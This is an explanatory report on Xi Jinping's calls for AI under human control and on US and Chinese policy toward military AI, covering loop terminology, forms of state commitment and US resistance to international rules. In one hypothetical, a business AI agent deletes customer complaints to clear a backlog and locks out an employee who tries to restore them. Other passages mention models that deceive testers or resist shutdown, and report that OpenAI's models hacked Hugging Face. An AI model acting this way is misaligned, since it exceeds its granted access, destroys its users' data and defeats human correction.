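# Xi Jinping's call for AI under human control, and how China and the United States approach military AI

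## Military uses of AI and the kinds of promise a state can make

Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, has called for artificial intelligence (AI) to remain under human control. AI here means software that does work that would otherwise require human perception, reasoning or language. Armed forces now use it in weapons, intelligence and planning. The United States government speaks more often of human judgment and responsibility than of control. But in November 2026, its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

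Human control means that people can decide, direct and stop what an AI system does. Two governments can endorse it and still mean different things, because the phrase doesn't specify what the system is for or which decisions people must make. The form of the promise also matters, because a president can abandon a remark overnight, while leaving a treaty takes formal steps that other countries will see.

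### Four military uses, and where a person stands in each

Specialists describe the person's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human out of the loop neither approves the system's actions nor supervises them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these positions to the weapon categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The operator of a "semi-autonomous" weapon counts as in the loop because that person selected the target or group of targets. The category includes fire-and-forget missiles, so a person can count as in the loop despite having no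 influence over the missile after launch.

Governments have not agreed on what they mean by human control, a human in the loop or a human on the loop. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) found limited clarity about national positions and about what states mean by these terms.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, may be an example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that searches an area and dives on what it finds. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the American law and security forum Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. Its software can reportedly pick and strike a target where no radio signal reaches it, in which case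 no person is involved after launch. An older drone, Israel's Harpy, could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s.

The same drone can operate under different degrees of human control, and an outside observer would have trouble telling which one was in force. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone flies its mission. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision on each attack.

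A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a commander, who then decides. For example, software can estimate how many civilians an air strike would probably hurt, and the commander weighs that number against the value of the target. The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) forbade the use of AI for such estimates unless it was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff who answer for the result. A commander who uses such a system is always in the loop, but may have less control over the decision than this suggests, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias. Systems that now give advice may also begin to act on it. Just Security notes that the company Scale AI has described an "agentic warfare" in which AI systems would go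 on from sorting information to planning and executing actions in several steps.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. AI could give leaders more time by processing the satellite and radar data in an early-warning system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. The president would still be in the loop for the launch order, but earlier in the chain, software might determine which signals reach a human analyst, with a human on the loop or no human involved. The 2024 framework addressed this by requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to informing or executing the president's decision to start or stop nuclear use.

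Cyber operations break into, disrupt or defend computer networks. One case in the framework is malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, or that spreads by itself. The person who releases such a program may then have no way of directing it. The Biden administration put this software in a "high-impact" class rather than banning it. Agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight, but they could waive one or more of those steps for up to a year at a time. The Congressional Research Service points out that Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities altogether, so an American promise about autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, would not cover such capabilities.

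### Forms of promise, from the loosest to the firmest

A leader's remark is the least binding kind of promise. The speaker can reword it in the next interview, and sometimes the public has only a colleague's account of what the leader said. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a television interview in which Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of a "major military operation".

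A readout is a summary of a meeting published by one government, and the other side may not have agreed to it. After President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese statement vaguer, since it listed AI alongside counternarcotics among subjects for cooperation. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the plan for talks in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), but Good Morning America reported that the leaders issued no joint statement.

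A readout carries more weight when both governments' versions match. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders met in Lima and affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Even so, either government can drop the commitment without a formal repeal, by leaving it out of its next readout.

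A government uses a white paper or position paper to set out its policy at length and under its own name. China's government published one in November 2025 in which it called for human control of weapons. The United States issued one in August 2018 to explain what it means by "appropriate" human judgment over force, and said that "appropriate" is "a flexible term". Such papers take longer to prepare than a remark, and a later change of policy is easier to notice. But a government can replace its paper at any time without another state's consent, and an officer who ignores the paper is not disobeying an order.

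An internal directive, by contrast, is an order. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz (2025) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say the directive does.

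Pentagon directives can change quickly. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. Congress does not have to approve a new version, but the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

In the same memorandum, Trump rescinded Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the 2024 framework. The framework's nuclear rule was strict in that agencies could not obtain waivers for prohibited uses, as Xiaodon Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The rule lasted about nineteen months. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential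 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum provides no comparable framework. Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, and other American orders may still require a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. However, a foreign government could not read the annex, and if it had relied on the 2024 rule, the president's signature alone would have been enough to remove that rule.

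Legislators can make a rule harder to undo by writing it into law, because a later president would need their votes to repeal it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into statute. It would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

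Directives and statutes bind a state's own officials but create no obligations to anyone abroad. A joint political commitment is a public but not legally binding promise between states. The State Department issued the main American example, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. Any of them can withdraw at once, though doing so would damage its reputation. A government can strengthen such a promise by ordering its own forces to keep it. The Biden administration did so in the 2024 framework by instructing agencies to adhere to the declaration in all military uses of AI, but that instruction ceased to apply when the framework did.

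A treaty is binding under international law. A state needs the agreement of other parties to change the terms, and it must normally give formal notice to leave, often months ahead. Because treaties bind states in this way, they are slow to make. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a text.

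### The same words about a launch, a drone and a chatbot

A government can promise human control over nuclear launches without giving up any warheads, and its head of state may never have to make a launch decision. How firmly the promise binds the government depends on its form. Americans have put roughly this promise into a readout, an internal prohibition and a draft law. A president can let the readout lapse by not repeating it and cancel the prohibition with a new order, but would need Congress to repeal the law if it were enacted.

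A promise of human control may greatly limit how an army can use drones. If control means that a person approves each target, a drone that loses its radio link must break off its attack, and an army facing heavy jamming gives up attacks it could otherwise make. American policy is looser, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander could meet that requirement before take-off, and the drone could then carry on alone.

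Nobody expects a person to approve every answer a chatbot gives. Trump's June 2026 memorandum defines controllability for AI systems in general as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when needed, so the correction can come after the mistake. The memorandum also limits who has that control. Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, so the maker of a chatbot the Pentagon relies on could not switch it off.

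### Dates, November 2023 to November 2026

- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold government talks on AI, the first time the two countries' leaders take up the subject.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials discuss AI risk in Geneva, according to Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*.
- 24 October 2024: The Biden administration publishes its national security memorandum on AI and the accompanying framework.
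- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi meet in Lima and affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 24 September 2025: The UN Security Council debates AI and international security, as described by Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.
- November 2025: China publishes a white paper that asks for human control of weapons.
- 9 January 2026: US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders a policy under which AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models.
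- 5 June 2026: Trump replaces Biden's memorandum and orders an update of Directive 3000.09.
- 10 June 2026: The Senate Armed Services Committee finishes its draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.
- September 2026: News reports carry an explicit call by Xi to keep AI always under human control.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent announces their understanding on military AI the next day.

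## What Xi Jinping and the Chinese government mean by human control

The Chinese government called for AI to stay under human control in October 2023. Xi does not seem to have used the phrase in a speech until July 2026. In between, he asked for "controllable" AI, a word that Chinese officials apply to several things, including censorship, computer security and independence from foreign suppliers. A Chinese promise of control may therefore have little to do with what an AI system might do by itself.

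### Statements from October 2023 to November 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), makes "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI, responsible for ensuring that it "always remains under human control". In a separate sentence on military AI, the ministry asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible, but does not mention human control.

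On 25 April 2025 Xi spoke about AI at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for new laws and for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure AI's "safety, reliability, and controllability". Party leaders had asked for the same three qualities in 2018, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, noted in a *Forum* on the 2025 session published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

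There is no sign that Xi used the phrase "under human control" in public in 2025. Xinhua's summary of his closed-door remarks in April does not contain it, though he may have talked about human control there, since outsiders saw only the summary. The phrase is also absent from *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), a speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November, in which he asked for AI that was "beneficial, safe and fair". In September he told an industry fair in Chongqing that AI should be an international public good, as Cao, Tan and Deng reported in *Global cooperation in AI highlighted* (2025).

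Press coverage from 2025 can mislead readers about what Xi himself said. *Human control in AI race*, in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, is about Premier Li Qiang, who warned that countries must weigh AI development against security risks. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, not Xi, spoke for China in the Security Council's debate on AI that September. The government included human control in its arms control white paper of 27 November as state policy, not as a quotation from Xi.

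In January 2026, Xi raised the danger of losing control at another Politburo study session, while discussing future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, mentions the session in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech Xi gave six months later.

Xi asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He gave it on 17 July at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he was attending in person for the first time. Much of the surrounding passage repeats what he had told the Politburo in April 2025, including the references to monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The demand for human control was new, as was a call near the end for measures "to forestall loss of control". Chen, Hall and Baptista, who covered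 the conference for Reuters, called these his clearest remarks to date on AI safety.

Xi repeated the phrase at the White House on 24 September, saying publicly that China and the United States had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In the Chinese account of the private talks, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi's sentence on human control comes straight after a proposal that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which concerns how people use AI more than how AI itself behaves. Hours earlier, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. If Trump was right about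 China's position, neither government would have to do anything new to meet Xi's demand.

At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi used the same ten Chinese characters as in July. They appear in Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, at the end of a paragraph about cooperation on drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. There, Xi said the two countries "should" ensure human control. A later paragraph on what both sides agreed covers an action plan for the relationship and does not mention AI. The readout also does not mention military decisions, the subject of the understanding that Bessent announced the next day.

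### The senses of "controllable"

The Chinese word is *kekong* (可控). In Chinese AI policy, according to Arcesati, control may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Political control means that the state decides what a system may tell people and which companies may offer it. Cybersecurity means that outsiders cannot break into the system or take it over. Relying on domestic technology means that no foreign government can cut off the country's chips and software. A system could meet all of these conditions and still do things its operators never intended. Control over a system's behaviour is a further sense, and the one that matters most to AI safety researchers.

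Xi used the word in two of these senses at the April 2025 session. In a passage about mastering advanced chips, he asked for AI hardware and software that was *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). Later, in a passage about risk, he asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a bilingual edition of the summary from an American think tank, translates *zizhu kekong* as "autonomous, controllable", which an English reader could take to mean machines that act by themselves. DigiChina prefers "independent" or "indigenous" for *zizhu*, because the phrase refers to freedom from foreign suppliers and interference. The word for "safe", *anquan* (安全), also means "secure", so a translator has to choose between protection from accidents and protection from enemies.

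"Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is harder to read as a remark about suppliers or censorship. A ministry can make a chatbot politically controllable with a licence and a list of forbidden topics, but these will not help if the chatbot acts in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop. Arcesati considers the July speech Xi's first known mention of this risk for AI specifically. Xi said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments should improve their safeguards.

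Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). An inherent risk would come from the system itself, such as a flaw in how a model works, while a secondary risk would come from the system's effects on the world. Arcesati takes the distinction as a hint that Xi may be concerned about flaws in model design. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share international researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

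Human control also has a broader meaning in China. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that Arcesati reads as extending human control to preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI. People could lose control in this sense if they stopped thinking about the decisions they hand over to AI, even if every system obeyed them.

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that refuses to discuss any topic the censors forbid and runs entirely on Chinese chips. A freight firm uses it as an agent, which can act on the firm's computers as well as answer questions. The firm gives it access to email and customer accounts and tells it to clear a backlog of complaints. The agent clears the backlog by deleting the complaints. When an employee tries to restore them, the agent changes the account permissions and locks the employee out.

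The model is controllable in the political sense, because it follows censorship rules and the state can order the company to withdraw it. It also qualifies as domestic technology. Its cybersecurity is debatable, because the agent did roughly what an intruder would have done, but with passwords the firm had given it. People have plainly lost control of its behaviour. On the broader view in the party journal, even a well-behaved agent might be a problem if the firm's managers no longer knew what their customers were complaining about.

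A model like this might well have reached the Chinese market lawfully. Wagner and Zhou wrote in 2025 that China's rules dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. In July 2026 Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, still found only modest requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. But at the time of the World AI Conference, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an initiative on governing AI agents. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, attended the conference and said speakers discussed whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

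By contrast, the behaviour of an American model that did exactly what the freight firm asked would be under control. But the model would fail the test of domestic technology, and its answers on politics might keep it off the Chinese market.

### The white paper's passage on military AI

A weapon can likewise follow commands and still be out of control in another sense. The Chinese government gives its position on this in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper and the first in twenty years devoted to arms control. Its four paragraphs on military AI open with drone swarms and other AI-assisted systems in recent wars. The stated aim is for military AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", the three adjectives Xi had used for AI in general.

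The Chinese government wants people to "take the ultimate responsibility" for military AI. This rule applies to China as well as other countries, but it only covers who answers for an attack, not who approves it. A general could accept responsibility for a strike even if a drone had chosen the target without human approval. The passage doesn't specify whether the responsible person is the operator, the commander or a political leader. It also says that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of wars. Mao Zedong made the same point in the 1930s, long before autonomous weapons existed, and it is hard to see how a government could break such a rule.

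The official English text requires "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". If the Chinese government applied this clause strictly, it would limit Chinese forces more than any other. But the government does not explain which weapons are relevant, and it has set out elsewhere which autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) quotes the Chinese wording as 始终处在人类控制之下, "under human control at all times", but the official English translation omits "at all times". Taken literally, the Chinese wording would forbid a drone from continuing on its own after losing its radio link, which the English text might allow.

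The stated purpose of preventing "unauthorized" actions suggests that control means a weapon does nothing its commanders have not ordered. Control has that meaning in the chapter on nuclear weapons, where the government promises to prevent any "unauthorized or accidental" launch and says that units strictly obey the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the armed forces. A drone that picks its own targets could meet this standard if a commander had authorised it to, but a drone that attacked outside its orders would violate it, as would a unit that acted without permission.

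Armed forces must use AI in accordance with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war. China was already bound by that law, so this requirement adds no new limit.

**No AI arms race.** The Chinese government says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it commits to advancing the country's "military intelligence", which here means the use of AI throughout its forces, not espionage. The pace will depend on China's security needs and on "global military revolution trends". Because the pace depends partly on what other armed forces are doing, China can keep up with them and still deny that it is racing. The government does not specify a number of weapons or level of spending that would break the promise. It makes a similar promise about nuclear weapons, and Mokry points out that the paper avoids Western demands for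 more openness about China's rapidly growing nuclear arsenal.

The government also stresses the need for a quality control system and a way of responding to risks. It says it takes measures against the spread of dangerous technology and is strengthening ethics training. These steps would apply to China's own forces and could prevent accidents even if China signed no international agreement. But foreign governments cannot judge them, because the paper sets no standards or dates and provides for no inspectors.

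**The right to develop the technology.** The remaining clauses are mostly about other countries. The government wants to eliminate "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that every country can develop and use technology "for peaceful purposes". It also opposes "overextending the concept of national security". These are its usual complaints about American export controls, and addressing them would not require China to give up anything. The qualification "peaceful" is odd in a passage on military AI. An advanced chip can train a model for a hospital or for an air force, and a seller has few ways to tell which, so a right to buy chips for peaceful uses would in practice help the buyer's armed forces too.

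The government wants a "universally inclusive" framework, with discussions at the UN. Earlier in the same chapter, it rejects rules written by "certain country blocs" as a substitute for norms that everyone accepts. It does not say which rules it means, but the Political Declaration that the State Department issued in 2023 fits the description. The government also asks "major countries" to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. That must include China as well as the United States, though each can judge for itself whether it is being prudent.

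### Competing explanations of China's motives

Specialists disagree about why Xi has begun to talk openly about human control. Some see real concern about safety. After the April 2025 session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's warning his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Wagner and Zhou were struck that the summary had a whole paragraph on safety, since such documents usually have only a sentence or two. Lu saw a further shift in 2026 and attributed it to the progress of Chinese companies. In Lu's account, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. As Chinese companies approached the frontier, those dangers became more immediate, and China had a greater need to show other countries that it takes them seriously.

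Helen Toner of Georgetown University was less impressed by the 2025 session. She found the message much the same as in earlier years, with no mention of large language models, agents or superintelligence, and the Politburo had chosen a lecturer known for computer vision and pattern recognition. Her criticism applies less to Xi's remarks in July 2026, when he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and spoke of losing control, though he still gave no example of an AI system that might escape human control.

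A second explanation is that Xi wants China to lead developing countries on AI. In July, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees it as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. In his speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years and AI cooperation centres for six regional groupings, and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote that officials in Washington were likely to dismiss such language but were not its intended audience. On this view, responsible leaders are expected to support human control, and Xi's wording would be unremarkable at a Western summit. The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise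 AI* argues that the real difference is over who gets to write the rules.

The third explanation is pressure against American export controls, and the best evidence for it is in the texts themselves. In the 2023 initiative the government opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain for AI. In July 2026 Xi asked for AI to stay under human control, and in his next sentence he called on countries to oppose the "overstretching" of national security. The white paper has the same combination. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read Xi's 2025 call for independent hardware and software as a direct response to American policy, but he was writing about self-reliance, not human control. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, also reported in early 2026 that Chinese officials had shunned the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, after Washington eased its ban on exports.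 That would be strange if Xi mainly wanted American chips.

A single speech can serve all three motives. They are easier to tell apart where they would lead Beijing to act differently, and the clearest case is open models, which anyone can download and run. Schaefer thinks their popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology, and Xi endorsed open source again in July. But more capable open models are more dangerous to release, because their makers cannot take them back. A government that cared most about influence would keep releasing such models, while one that feared losing control would hold some back.

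Chen and colleagues noted that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. Arcesati could not tell whether officials were worried about alignment or about leaking valuable technology. The details of any restriction would help show which. If regulators also withheld a model from Chinese users because it had deceived its testers or resisted a shutdown, safety would be the most likely reason. If they cut off only foreigners, protecting Chinese know-how would seem more likely.

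China's domestic rules could also show what the government means by human control. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Tests of whether an agent stops when told to would be good evidence that the government is concerned about how AI behaves, but more tests for forbidden political content would not. Arcesati is similarly watching whether research on technical safety speeds up or the government tightens its control over the industry.

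The export-control explanation would be stronger if Chinese officials offered limits on AI only in return for access to chips, or lost interest in human control once Washington relaxed its rules. For military AI, a more informative sign would be China accepting a limit that put it at a disadvantage, such as a published order that defined "relevant weapons systems" and applied to its own forces. Mokry doubts that Beijing will go that far in arms control. She expects it to promote new norms at the UN and take some steps to reduce risk, while keeping its capabilities secret and avoiding limits that would restrict it as much as its rivals.

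## Why the United States rejects international control of AI

American officials object to an international body deciding what human control of AI means and whether a country has maintained it, though they rarely argue against human control itself. The American delegate raised this objection at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, speaking right after the Chinese delegate in a debate on AI and international security.

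### The Security Council debate

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, opened by asking states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, partly agreed. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Ma called it essential to keep AI under human control and to "prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention". He did not propose a treaty, and his wording could allow a weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches. He was clearer about institutions, saying the UN should have a "central role" in governing AI.

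Ma's sentence on weapons is missing from the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), where he asks only for "security and controllability", and from the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. Apparently this was not the line Beijing most wanted people abroad to remember, though summaries always leave something out.

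Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, spoke next. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, he said. He accepted that AI could be dangerous in military hands, and warned that improper use could erode deterrence and destabilise relations between states. But he proposed a national remedy, in which American security agencies would follow the standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in American law, and the rest of the world could rely on "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". He did not mention human control of weapons.

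Ma had raised the questions of what weapons may do and who should write the rules, and Kratsios answered only the second. A government could agree with Ma about weapons and still refuse to give the UN any authority over them. The Russian delegate also had doubts about the forum, questioning whether AI in general belonged on the Council's agenda and complaining that Western states had too many of its seats.

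### The American case and the objections to it

Kratsios (2026) gave a longer version of the argument in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He began by claiming that regulation slows innovation. He said fear had kept nuclear power from delivering abundance for decades and could do the same to AI. He also argued that policies based on speculative risks protect established companies and shut out developing countries.

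Some evidence supports the point about established companies. In September 2026 the heads of two leading American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements the two executives had in mind. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, described to the Council how his staff had turned to closed American models for help with their defence after OpenAI's models hacked the company that summer. The closed models' safeguards blocked the requests, so his staff used an open Chinese model.

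But nuclear power is an awkward example for Kratsios, because accidents, as well as rules, turned people against it. He conceded in the same speech that a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI in the United States, and that regulation could help earn that trust. The administration had already acknowledged in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. An army that can't predict what its software will do has reason to field it slowly, even where no law requires it to.

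Kratsios argues that rules should deal with particular uses and sectors. Hospitals and banks have different problems, and regulators who already know those problems can update their existing rules. This is a reasonable argument against one worldwide law for all AI, but a much weaker one against a narrow military limit, which is itself a rule about a particular use. A ban on letting software launch nuclear weapons, for example, would place no burden on companies that make chatbots.

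The administration also believes that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain militarily, as it wrote in the plan's introduction, quoted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The day the plan was published, Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), to get American technology, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide. Washington therefore does want global rules of a kind, but it would rather spread them by selling American systems than by voting on them at the UN.

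However, a lead over China does not protect the United States from losing control of its own AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who briefed the Council in 2025, said that nobody yet knew how to reliably control the most advanced AI. If he is right, the leading country will probably face the danger first. A lead also gives the United States leverage in negotiations, and an American president who waits could have less of it if Chinese companies keep catching up.

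Trump rejected combining American and Chinese AI efforts in September 2026. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), a copy of an Al Jazeera report. This is a serious objection to sharing technology and to any pause that would give China time to catch up. It doesn't apply to an agreement to warn each other of accidents or to keep people in charge of particular decisions, because neither would require the United States to reveal how its best models work.

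The United States also needs other countries to adopt its standards willingly. One assessment in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found that the Action Plan treated partner countries largely as customers or obstacles, and sought to make them dependent on American products. Kratsios seems to have anticipated this complaint in New Delhi, where he promised buyers that they would own their systems and control their data.

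The distrust of international bodies rests on two objections that are hard to reconcile. Kratsios described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". A body that nobody obeys cannot take away a country's independence, though he may have had different bodies in mind. In the Action Plan, the administration complained of vague codes of conduct and of Chinese influence on the organisations that write them. The Chinese government published its own plan the same month. As Just Security noted in a comparison of the two, the Chinese plan called for common standards and did not name the United States or any other country, which was probably the better way to win votes.

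If China has too much influence in these organisations, American absence would give it more. The administration partly accepts this. Tech Policy Press' critical *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* and the R Street Institute's sympathetic *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* both highlight its instruction to "leverage" the American position in such bodies and argue for American approaches there. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, and no treaty binds a country that declines to join, so capture is a greater danger where other countries can act without American consent. If enough of them adopt a Chinese-backed technical standard, American companies will have to meet it to sell in those countries.

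The final reason is the suspicion that rivals would not comply. Officials seldom say this openly, but Trump's remarks depend on it. He said that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". Slowing down would threaten that lead only if China did not slow by the same amount.

Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety to the Council as areas where governments agreed on rules despite distrusting each other. Bengio thought AI agreements would need new ways to check compliance, in both software and hardware, and said researchers were working on them. Washington can fairly reply that its security should not depend on tools that are still in development. But some promises are worth keeping even if the other side cheats. An American president would gain nothing by handing a launch decision to unreliable software because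 China had done so.

### Limits that Washington accepts

On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before supplying advanced American chips to customers there, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they could not buy at home.

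That is robust regulation by most standards, and it applies well beyond American territory. The administration can reconcile it with the rest of its policy because the United States writes the rule, decides who gets a licence and can reverse its decisions. Countries subject to the rule see it differently. In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that measures taken "in the name of safety" must not become a means of denying technology to others. Kratsios had warned the Council about centralised control a year earlier, but a Malaysian company that has to apply to Washington for a licence might see that requirement as centralised control too.

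At home, Trump has preferred to ask companies to cooperate. In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may help it choose those partners.

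The scheme is voluntary on paper, and Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The test covers only a model's skill at attacking and defending computer networks, not whether it obeys instructions or can be shut down. The results are secret, so a foreign government would learn little from the arrangement. Still, officials would have had no reason to want to see the models before other organisations received them if they thought the risks were imaginary.

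Talks with Beijing are a third exception. In September 2026, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match. The two are easier to reconcile if the administration's real objection is to outside authority, because a bilateral channel has no secretariat and no majority that could outvote the United States, and either government can stop using it.

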